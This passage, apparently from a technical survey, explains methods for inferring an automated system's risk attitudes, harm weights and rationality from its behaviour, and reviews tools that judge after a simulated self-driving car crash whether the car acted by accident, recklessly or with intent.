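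Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, built an algorithm around a broad family of such attitudes, the coherent risk measures. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one plan costs no more than another whatever happens, it counts as no riskier.
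- Adding a sure cost of three seconds raises the risk by exactly three.
- Doubling every possible cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

The ordinary average meets these conditions, and so do the average of the worst third, which is an example of conditional value-at-risk, and the worst possible outcome alone. A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every coherent risk measure is the highest average cost under any distribution in some set of probability distributions. Singh and colleagues call this set the risk envelope. A risk-neutral agent's envelope contains only the true probabilities. In the dent example, the envelope of the driver who looks at the worst third contains every probability of a dent from 0 to 3%.

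The envelope can also represent an agent that is unsure of the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10 and also when black does. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope containing many mixtures does, because the person judges each bet by the mixture that is worst for that bet.

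The algorithm estimates the envelope by starting with all possible probability distributions. Each observed choice rules some of them out, if that choice was the best one for the agent. In a simulated example with three possible events and known costs, about 20 choices brought the estimate close to the true envelope.

When the costs are also unknown, the choices constrain products of probabilities and cost weights, such as H × q. The algorithm tries to separate the two factors by requiring the probabilities to add up to one and scaling the weights to do the same. This can work if the same kind of cost arises in several of the possible events. In the van example, injury is possible only if a child steps out, so the separation would still fail.

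### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly kept going, accelerated or slowed down (30% chance each), or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

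After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them. This task was too complex for the method of ruling out distributions, so the researchers used a likelihood based on the risk of each possible manoeuvre rather than its average cost. They compared the result with an otherwise similar risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22% smaller and an average improvement of about 11%. Its predictions of the cars' speed difference ranged from 0.3% worse to 23.1% better.

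The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model's predictions for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. In this person's estimated envelope, the chance of the leader slowing down ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, although the true chance was 30%. The two models gave this driver similar cost weights, so most of the improvement came from the envelope. When the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would move closer. The risk-sensitive model's worst predictions came when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. It offered almost no improvement for another participant, who stayed about three car lengths behind and whose envelope had no clear bias.

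These results show that allowing for risk improves predictions of how some people drive, but they are weaker evidence about why people drive that way. The cautious participant may have been averse to risk, or may have overestimated how often the leader braked. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have formed their own estimates of the probabilities during training. Telling half of the participants the true probabilities would have helped separate these explanations.

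### Learning a utility function

Economists more often represent attitudes to risk with a curved utility function. An agent is risk-averse if its utility rises more slowly as its total reward grows, because a gain then adds less utility than an equal loss removes. It is risk-seeking if its utility rises faster as its total reward grows. Singh and colleagues object that, in this theory, even slight caution about moderate losses implies absurd caution about large ones.

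*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a reason to use utility functions anyway. Offered either €50 for sure or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, many people would take the €50 if they had earned nothing so far, but would gamble if they already had €1,000. A curved utility function can explain this change. Under the risk measures in the driving experiment, money already earned shifts the value of both options by the same amount, so it can't change the choice.

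The researchers told 15 members of their lab all the probabilities in a small five-step game with monetary rewards, then asked what they would do at each point. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. The group was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the result is evidence against any model in which choices depend only on the current state.

Their algorithms assume that the evaluator already knows the reward function and wants to learn the utility function U that the agent applies to its total reward. If every action has a guaranteed result, U has no effect on behaviour, so only situations involving chance are informative. Even then, behaviour in one environment is usually consistent with many utility functions. Suppose the gamble pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the person takes the €50 instead. If we set the utility of €0 to zero, this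 choice shows only that the utility of €50 is at least half that of €150.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments, two utility functions can explain the same behaviour perfectly but lead to entirely different policies once the probabilities or rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly ideal under one can be a poor choice under the other.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range because they offer different gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure similarly varies the gambles by adjusting the odds. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an evaluator who knew all the agent's optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards could identify U exactly, if there were at least three states, two actions and two steps. No evaluator will ever have that much data, so the theorem shows only that the remaining uncertainty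 comes from limited observations.

One of their algorithms checks whether a proposed utility function is compatible with the data from several environments, and another searches for a compatible one. Neither can find a car's harm weight on its own, because both need the reward function as an input, and the harm weight is part of that function. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the utility together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, but do not solve it.

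### Choosing the next question

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many choices added nothing to the estimate of a risk envelope because earlier ones had already ruled out the same distributions. They therefore had the learning system favour events likely to test unexplored parts of the envelope. In a car-following game, for instance, the leading car could brake more often if the driver's response to braking was still uncertain. With this method, the estimates converged faster and varied less from run to run.

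*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) gives the evaluator full control of the probabilities. The evaluator starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure, and assumes one is correct. In each round, the evaluator designs a situation, the agent chooses its best action, and the evaluator updates the weight on each candidate.

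The update uses regret, which is how much worse the agent's choice was than the best available choice, according to a given candidate. Return to the driver choosing between a dent and a 200-second delay. If the driver takes the dent, a candidate who is risk-neutral and treats a dent as 300 seconds has a regret of 100 seconds. A candidate who looks at the worst third and treats a dent as 100 seconds has none. The weight on each candidate is proportional to

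exp(−k × its total regret so far),

where k controls how quickly the evaluator rejects candidates that fit poorly.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, for any two different candidates there is a situation in which they choose differently. The result requires at least three possible levels of cost. With only two, every candidate picks the action with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, so we can't infer their risk attitudes from their choices.

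To design the next question, their algorithm can look for a situation in which the best choice under either of the two leading candidates would be much worse than optimal under the other. In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and designed questions identified it much faster. A human driver would not answer 5,000 questions, but an evaluator with a copy of a car's software could run that many in simulation.

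The finite list is the method's main weakness. When Cheng and colleagues left the true risk attitude off the list, the designed questions eventually led to the nearest candidate. This is reasonable if the list covers the possibilities finely, but it can mislead an evaluator who has left out the right kind of explanation. For example, a car that follows a fixed speed rule has no risk attitude, but the candidates' weights will still add up to one. The evaluator should check whether even the best candidate has a large total regret, and should test it on new situations.

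The proofs also assume that the agent always makes its best choice. How much an evaluator can infer without that assumption is a separate problem. Singh and colleagues studied people, as did Lazzati and Metelli, while Cheng and colleagues used simulated agents. None of the experiments tested the methods on self-driving cars. Cheng and colleagues add that an evaluator studying driving could not choose the probabilities freely, because the cars in any test must obey the laws of physics.

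## How much must the evaluator assume about the system's rationality?

A rationality model is an assumption about how an agent turns its goals and beliefs into actions. The algorithms discussed so far assume that an agent pursues its goal either perfectly or with random lapses, but people often fail in ways that aren't random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, but the behaviour is equally consistent with wanting to finish even later and overestimating it. An evaluator whose model allows only random lapses can't tell which explanation is right.

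### One policy, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. The evaluator sees only the policy, p(R), and wants to know R.

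At least three pairs explain why the car holds its speed past the van:

- A rational planner has a reward function R that penalises delay heavily and injuries lightly.
- An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action by its own standard, has the reward function −R. Delay now earns a large reward and injury a small one, and the planner reliably misses out on the reward for delay.
- An indifferent planner produces the same policy for every reward function, and its reward is zero everywhere.

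Any reward function can explain any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. The car might therefore value children's safety above everything else but have a planner that is very bad at protecting them.

Observing the agent in more environments reduces the uncertainty about its goals that remains when the rationality model is correct, but it doesn't help the evaluator determine which rationality model is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the evaluator already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further tests would add nothing.

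### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its goal, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by its description length, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

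The proof has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that produces the policy, whatever it is. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for this pair into a program for the policy. The policy's description is therefore at most slightly longer than the pair's.
2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a contrived pair. One option is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another is a planner that maximises its immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
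3. Each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

"Slightly" here means by a fixed amount that depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a very short name, so the result covers only languages that express these basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

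Whatever the correct pair is, negating both its planner and its reward function gives an anti-rational explanation with the same policy and almost the same length. The evaluator therefore can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the contrived ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account of a person must specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to quantify this difference. The policy records what people pay but not which part of it is a mistake.

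This reasoning may be too strong, because it would also apply to physics. A single law that lists every event could "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. The correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Even then, it would be only two minus signs shorter than its negation, so the evaluator would need some other reason to choose between them.

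### Incompetence or indifference?

A system may act recklessly because it is competently pursuing speed or because it is pursuing safety badly. Suppose two cars hold their speed past the van, where slowing down would add 5.4 seconds and a child steps out once in a million passes. The impatient car has a harm weight of 10 million seconds, so the extra risk is as bad as a 4.5-second delay and holding speed is the right choice. The short-sighted car has a harm weight of 100 million seconds, which makes the same risk as bad as a 45-second delay. It should slow down, but it doesn't because its planner accounts only for what the sensors can detect.

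An evaluator who assumes that both cars are competent will conclude that their harm weights are below 12 million seconds. The short-sighted car's actual weight is more than eight times that limit. The mistake would also lead the evaluator to the wrong repair, because raising this car's harm weight would not make its planner consider the space behind the van.

Shah and colleagues simulate a similar error. Their overconfident agent overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result. It underestimates its chance of slipping, so it takes the shortest path to a reward, right beside a large area of penalties. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were accurate would conclude that it gave the penalties little weight.

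Such beliefs may persist even in a system that learns. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI system that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world and learns from data that depend on its actions. If none of the models it can represent is correct, more data can't make its beliefs fully accurate. A car like this could drive recklessly even if it planned perfectly well from its beliefs.

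Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, if the evaluator knows what kind of irrationality to expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its path doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the danger.

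### Assuming some competence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that evaluators need what they call normative assumptions, which nobody can derive from observations alone. These are assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, which suggests that they already share many such assumptions.

The evaluator can rule out the anti-rational planner by assuming that the agent does better than chance at achieving its goal. Banning the other contrived planner-reward pairs one by one is less effective, because they can be combined. For example, a planner might be indifferent in half of all states and maximise a made-up reward in the rest.

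A more detailed assumption about how the agent plans can also explain why it fails. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches ahead for a limited time, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. In one example, an agent trying to reach a blue gem uses its first key on a nearby door, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys first, and never gets the gem. The algorithm still infers the correct goal because its model of the agent allows for failures to plan far enough ahead.

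This approach is most useful when the possible goals are distinct, such as a red gem and a blue one, but the weight a system gives to harm is a matter of degree. If the evaluator allows for limited foresight, the fast pass beside the van fits almost any harm weight, and the inferred weight depends on how much foresight the evaluator assumes.

### Learning the agent's biases first

An evaluator could measure an agent's biases on tasks where the agent's goal is already known, instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. They used an optimal agent, five agents with systematic biases, and a version of each that also made random errors.

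For each agent, they trained a neural network to plan as the agent did, using 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until its behaviour matched the agent's. An optimal planner that used the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum true reward. The average was 79.7% when they instead trained the network to imitate an agent with only random errors, and 67.0% when they trained it to imitate an optimal agent.

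The method did less well with agents that took excessive risks. It scored 82.1% for the overconfident agent, against 87.5% for assuming optimality. For the overconfident agent that also made random errors, it scored 79.2%, against 84.1% for assuming random errors alone. But an evaluator would need to know which assumption to use, since assuming optimality scored only 7.0% for the second agent.

The neural network also introduced errors. With an optimal agent, the method scored 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

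In another experiment, which shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, the researchers learned the planner and the rewards together, without any tasks whose rewards were known. The average score was 86.4% if the network started out as an optimal planner and 2.6% if it didn't.

These scores are weak evidence about harm weights, because an inferred reward could score well by identifying the best square even if it got the size of the penalties wrong. It is also hard to find suitable tasks for a self-driving car. An evaluator can tell the car where to go, but is still trying to find out how much weight it gives to injuries on the way. Parking or route-finding tasks might show how far ahead the car plans, but applying that result to the van case would require the car to plan in the same way there. Shah and colleagues describe even their assumption of consistent planning across similar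 tasks as strong.

### Using code, training rewards and logs

Evaluators of an engineered system may have information that observers of humans lack. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of such information with a poker game. Alice's hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confident manner as a sign that he has that pair.

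Her action fits both explanations, but examining her algorithm could show which is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This test works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest.

If developers wrote the car's planner by hand, an evaluator may be able to read its harm weight and its estimate of the danger directly. They can check that a variable does what its name suggests by changing its value and seeing whether the car's speed responds as expected. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what one can infer from the policy alone.

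A learned policy is harder to interpret because the code may specify how to train and run a neural network without containing a separate planner or reward function for the finished car. Running the network in simulation reveals more of its policy, but the theorem already assumes the evaluator knows the policy.

The training reward provides new information because it can help separate incompetence from indifference, relative to the goal the developers specified. If slowing beside the van would have earned the car more training reward than holding its speed, the fast pass was a failure by the developers' standard. If holding speed earned more, the car did what its developers rewarded, and the training reward undervalued safety.

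A self-driving car's training reward doesn't show that its network has the goal of avoiding injuries, since a car that merely slows beside vans could have earned the same reward. The evaluator can check sensor logs to see whether the car received any data about the van, which helps to identify a failure of perception, but would have to examine the network's internal workings to learn how it used that data.

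### Which wrong assumptions matter?

Any practical rationality model will be partly wrong, and the algorithm may not flag the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless when the evaluator knows the whole policy.

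If an agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, an evaluator can misjudge how random the agent's choices are and still infer a reward that ranks every policy correctly in the same environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the mistake has the same effect as multiplying the whole reward function by a constant.

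Suppose the risk of holding speed is as bad for the car as a 4.5-second delay, but its choices are twice as noisy as the evaluator thinks. The car will hold its speed on 61% of passes when slowing would delay it by 5.4 seconds, and on 29% when slowing would delay it by 2.7. An algorithm that can adjust both penalties will estimate each at half its correct size, so their ratio, the harm weight, will still be correct. An evaluator who fixes the penalty for delay at one point per second will estimate H × q at 11 seconds from the first set of passes and 8 from the second, when the correct value is 10.

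*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated agents that ranged from random to optimal and found that slightly underestimating an agent's rationality was safer than overestimating it. When data were scarce, underestimating it even worked better than using the true value.

Assuming that the agent acts optimally is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, this assumption is not robust to any misspecification.

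Even the noisy models can fail badly if the evaluator has the wrong discount factor for later rewards. Skalse and Abate give an example with three states, which we can adapt to a car that avoids a road lined with parked vans. Suppose the car's discount factor is 0.99, but the evaluator thinks it is 0.98. The evaluator could explain the car's choice with a reward function that subtracts 985 points when the car enters the road and adds 1,000 one step later, when it leaves. At 0.98, the later reward is worth 980 points, so the car would lose 5 points by taking the road and should stay away. At the true value of 0.99, the later reward is worth 990, so under the same reward function the car would gain 5 points by taking the road.

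A more accurate discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because larger bonuses and charges can magnify any remaining error. Skalse and Abate note that developers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to find out afterwards which one they used. Training records would help, but a learned policy may not behave exactly like the best policy for that discount factor.

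Small errors about the chances of outcomes can be just as damaging. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of a child stepping out at 1 in a million, while the car puts it at 1.1 in a million. The evaluator might infer a reward function that includes 100 points for every fast pass and a penalty of 100 million points if a child steps out during one. These terms cancel out on average under the evaluator's estimate, but under the car's they add up to an expected loss of 10 points per fast pass, which is enough to outweigh a 5.4-second delay.

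These are worst cases, and both examples use strange reward functions. An evaluator who allows only penalties for delay and injury would exclude those functions, and a 10% error about the car's belief would then change the estimated harm weight by only about 10%. But this restriction is a normative assumption, and under it the evaluator could not distinguish a car that avoids injuries from one that only avoids driving fast past vans.

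## After a crash, can an investigator tell accident from recklessness or intent?

A crash investigator needs to know whether the car aimed to cause the collision, was indifferent to the danger, or took reasonable care and hit someone anyway. This is a narrower task than recovering the car's whole reward function. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." They point out that a court can't replay a human driver's thoughts, so it decides whether the driver's actions were consistent with a purpose. They propose judging a car's program by the same standard.

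### Agency and the intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the car with the most and least dangerous drivers that could have been in its place. The investigator starts from a model of the street and chooses which policies to allow in the comparison. For each moment before the crash, a program called a model checker then computes three probabilities:

- P_max is the highest probability of a collision that any allowed policy could have produced from that moment on.
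- P_min is the lowest.
- P_car is the probability under the car's own policy.

The scope of agency measures how much the driver's choices could matter:

agency = P_max − P_min.

The intention quotient measures where the car's policy falls in that gap:

quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A quotient of 1 means that no allowed policy was more likely to cause the collision, and a quotient of 0 means that no allowed policy was less likely to cause it. The quotient is weak evidence when the agency is close to zero.

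To judge a whole recording, the investigator averages the agency over all its moments. They also average the quotient, weighting each moment by its agency. Suppose the quotient is 0.2 at a moment when the agency is 0.9, and 1 at a moment when the agency is 0.1. The weighted average is 0.28, lower than the simple average of 0.6, because the car looked most dangerous when it could do least about the outcome.

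In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues reached a verdict only when average agency was at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence that the car intended the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not. They treated anything else as insufficient evidence. They set the threshold for intent below 1 because a car that is trying to hit someone may do it imperfectly. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, lists three reasons: the car's training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a world slightly different from the real one.

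### A collision at a crosswalk

The test case is a simulated street where a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery, so braking sometimes has no effect. The car can travel at up to 5 metres per second, and at each step it brakes, accelerates or coasts. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because the researchers considered them unrealistic. Leaving them out raises P_min, which lowers both the agency and the quotient. The simulation is also coarse, for example in counting a car that passes four metres from the pedestrian as having hit them.

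In the recorded crash, the car's quotient was 0.73, meaning it behaved much like a car trying to hit the pedestrian. But its agency was only 0.18, because a car trying to avoid the pedestrian would not have done much better on that road, so the result was inconclusive.

The researchers then varied the length and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's willingness to step in front of a car, and whether the truck was there, but kept the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian. They generated scenarios five at a time, drawing these values at random. With the first five added to the original, the quotient was 0.78 and the agency 0.33. With 21 scenarios, the quotient reached 0.84 and the agency 0.50, which was enough for a verdict of intent. The analysis took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

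This verdict applies more to the car's policy than to the crash. The extra scenarios raised the average agency because some had drier roads or a clear view, but the agency in the recorded crash is still 0.18. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the car tends to drive at pedestrians and that even a careful car might well have hurt this pedestrian.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then tested three policies on the same crash. The original recording was not enough to tell them apart with any confidence, but a single scenario with high agency separated them clearly. One policy ended with a quotient of 0.86 after 21 scenarios, and another with 0.14 after 26. The method reached its limit of 100 scenarios without a decision on the third, which had a quotient of about 0.53.

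Cano Córdoba had programmed the car that scored 0.86 to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the one that scored 0.14 to drive cautiously, and the one that scored 0.53 to ignore the pedestrian. The scores put the three cars in the right order, but they come from handwritten policies in one handmade scenario, and the thesis describes them as a demonstration. It suggests that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what each car intended.

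The label "insufficient evidence" is misleading for the car that ignores pedestrians. After 100 scenarios its agency was 0.64, well above the threshold, and its quotient had settled in the middle range, so more scenarios would not have moved it toward either end. The thesis itself treats a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence, which is more useful than giving no verdict.

### When haste looks like intent

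A reckless car can get the maximum score of 1. Take the car that passes the parked van at 40 km/h to save 5.4 seconds, and let the event be a serious injury. If the investigator allows only two policies, driving at 40 km/h and driving at 20 km/h, the car's quotient is 1 because the faster pass is the more dangerous of the two, even though the car's only purpose is to save time.

If a child steps out once in a million passes, the agency is 0.00000045, and the method gives no verdict. The investigator then adds scenarios in which a child always steps out. The car still can't see the child in time to change its speed, so the injury probabilities are 50% and 5%, and the agency is 0.45. There is still no verdict if the threshold for agency is 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.4 the method finds evidence that the car intended to injure the child.

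The choice of policies matters as much as the threshold. If the investigator also includes a policy that steers into the child and always causes a serious injury, the agency rises to 0.95. The quotient of the car that holds its speed then falls from 1 to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47, even though the car itself is unchanged.

The thesis argues that when a pedestrian is still far from the road, a car out to cause harm would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, whereas a reckless car would drive on regardless. The reckless car's failure to wait lowers its quotient, but only if the scenarios include a chance to wait and the comparison includes a policy that takes it. The quotient cannot distinguish the two cars when driving fast is also the best way to hit someone.

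False beliefs cause a similar problem. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera software misreads 30 km/h speed-limit signs as 80, so the car speeds up to 80 in those zones. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to drive at the limit. The thesis accepts this as an inherent limitation but defends the result, because the fault is systematic and other road users face the same danger either way. This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker one for saying that it intended to speed. The distinction matters when judging the manufacturer, because shipping faulty camera software is different from building a car to break the law.

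All three probabilities also change if the model of the street is wrong, for example if the simulated pedestrians are more careful than real ones or the brakes are better. The researchers also note that a neural network would first need to be translated into a policy that fits the model.

The thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. In the crosswalk case, lowering the upper threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 would result in a guilty verdict for the car that ignores pedestrians, and raising it to 0.9 would result in no verdict for the car that drives at them.

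The thesis adds two refinements to the original method. One measures avoidance by replacing the probability of reaching a collision with the probability of avoiding it. The agency stays the same, and the avoidance quotient is 1 minus the intention quotient. The cautious car, with an intention quotient of 0.14, therefore scores 0.86 for avoidance, which shows that its policy is good at preventing collisions on that street, whatever the reason.

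The other refinement defines commitment, which many philosophers consider central to intention. A car is committed to a collision if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high whenever the collision is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This could help distinguish a car that pursues a pedestrian from one whose quotient is high only now and then. As written, though, every car that crashes meets the definition, because the collision is already certain at the moment of impact and the condition holds automatically from then on. So an investigator would also have to specify how early the commitment must begin.

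### Questioning the car's program

Judson and colleagues instead use a tool called soid, which answers an investigator's questions about the car's program. It doesn't produce an overall score. The investigator uses each answer to decide what to ask next, much as a lawyer does when cross-examining a witness.

Their main example is a simulated collision at an intersection. The car under investigation does not have the right of way, and another car is approaching with its right turn signal on. The first car moves into the intersection, the other drives straight ahead, and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the car with different rewards, and all three make this same move:

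- The standard car lost many points for crashing and gained points for speed. It lost nothing for moving without the right of way if this was safe.
- The impatient car gained points only for speed.
- The pathological car gained many points for crashing and a few for speed.

Entering the intersection is reasonable if the other car is about to turn off, but a car that is indifferent to crashes or trying to cause one might also enter. The investigator therefore has to ask what each kind of car would have done in other circumstances.

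The tool starts from the car's log, which includes facts such as the other car's position and turn signal. The investigator replaces some of these facts with a range of values. The tool then runs the program with symbols in place of those values and records the conditions for each possible path through the code. A solver checks whether any values in the range lead to the behaviour in question.

An investigator can use a "might" counterfactual query to check whether the car would have waited in at least one of the situations, or a "would" query to check whether it would have moved in all of them. The answer covers every situation in the range, whereas the crosswalk analysis relied on a random sample of scenarios. If the solver finds a situation in which the car waits, it returns the details so the investigator can examine them and ask further questions.

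Judson and colleagues asked whether each car might have waited if the other car's turn signal had been different. They then let the other car's position vary too.

| Car | Might it have waited with a different turn signal? | Might it have waited with a different signal or position? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |
| Time per car | About 8 seconds | 139 to 280 seconds |

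The turn-signal query separates the standard car from the other two. That car entered the intersection because the other car seemed to be turning off the road, so the collision looks like an accident caused by a misleading signal. The position query separates the impatient car from the pathological one, because the impatient car never waits. This query took much longer because there were 19 possible routes through the program instead of three. It adds nothing about the standard car, because it includes every situation in the turn-signal query, and the standard car had already waited in one of those.

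These answers are clues to a purpose but do not prove one. The pathological car waits in at least one situation, but so might a car with a programming error. When the researchers designed the example, they wanted to know whether the car would have waited to bait the other car into crossing its path if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, but they tested a wider range of situations. To establish baiting, an investigator would need to check whether waiting makes a crash more likely in the situations where the car waits.

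The impatient car's answers are ambiguous too. It may ignore turn signals because crashes don't matter to it, or because it never learned what turn signals mean. Its training reward helps with interpreting the answers, because it gave the car some reason to avoid crashes but none that concerned harm to anyone else. The car lost no points for a collision itself, but a crash ended the trip, so the car missed the 2,000 points for finishing.

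Counterfactual queries can also show whether a mistaken belief contributed to a crash. Judson and colleagues describe a pedestrian hidden behind a turning truck. An automated system at the intersection detects the pedestrian, misclassifies them as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors later detect the pedestrian, but too late for it to stop. The investigator can ask whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the blame falls on the intersection's system. If both are no, warnings had little effect on the car's braking, so the mistake made little difference.

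Because the tool examines the whole program, it can also account for faults outside the part that learned from data. In another test, a program used a person's height and weight to classify their health risk. It expected metric units but received pounds and inches, so it calculated far too low a body mass index and classified a high-risk person as low-risk. The learned decision rule was correct, so examining it alone would not have revealed the error. The tool confirmed in about four seconds that the program would have classified the same person as high-risk at some other weight.

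The tool only shows what the car would have decided given particular information, so the investigator doesn't need a model of the street to use it. That also means it can't show whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. With enough time and access, an investigator could use the tool to find out what the car was responding to, and the agency calculation to find out whether its response affected the outcome.

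Access is the main obstacle. The tool needs the program's code, and the investigator must be able to trust that the log is accurate and that the code is the version the car was running. The 2023 version assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not support deep neural networks. The researchers call this support an important next step because many modern machine-learned agents rely on such networks.

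### Intended effects and side effects

The intention quotient measures how likely a policy is to bring about an event, not whether the event was a reason for choosing that policy. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by reasons, so that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

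In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

We can apply this test to the impatient car beside the van, whose harm weight is 10 million seconds. Passing at 40 km/h carries a 0.5-in-a-million chance of a serious injury, which the car treats as equal to a 5-second delay. Passing at 20 km/h delays the car by 5.4 seconds and carries a risk equal to another 0.5 seconds, for a total of 5.9. If the slow pass were guaranteed to get the car there just as early, its total would fall to 0.5 seconds. The car would then choose the slow pass, so it intended to save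 time. If the slow pass were instead guaranteed to cause the same injuries as the fast one, its total would rise to 10.4 seconds. The car would still choose the fast pass, so the injuries are a side effect. The quotient for this car was 1 when the investigator allowed only two speeds.

An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose a malicious car dislikes delay but values each serious injury it causes as much as saving 20 million seconds. The fast pass is then worth 10 seconds to it. The slow pass is worth 1 second if we guarantee that the car arrives just as early, and 4.6 seconds if we guarantee the same injuries. It becomes as good as the fast pass only when we guarantee both. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to sets of outcomes and require that no smaller set would pass it, which means this car intended both the injuries and the early arrival.

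Calling an injury a side effect does not excuse it. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent also includes side effects that are almost certain. A car that drives through a pedestrian in plain view to save a few seconds has no direct intent to hurt them, but it would meet the standard for indirect intent. If a hidden child steps out once in a million passes, the injury is far from certain, and recklessness is the more natural charge.

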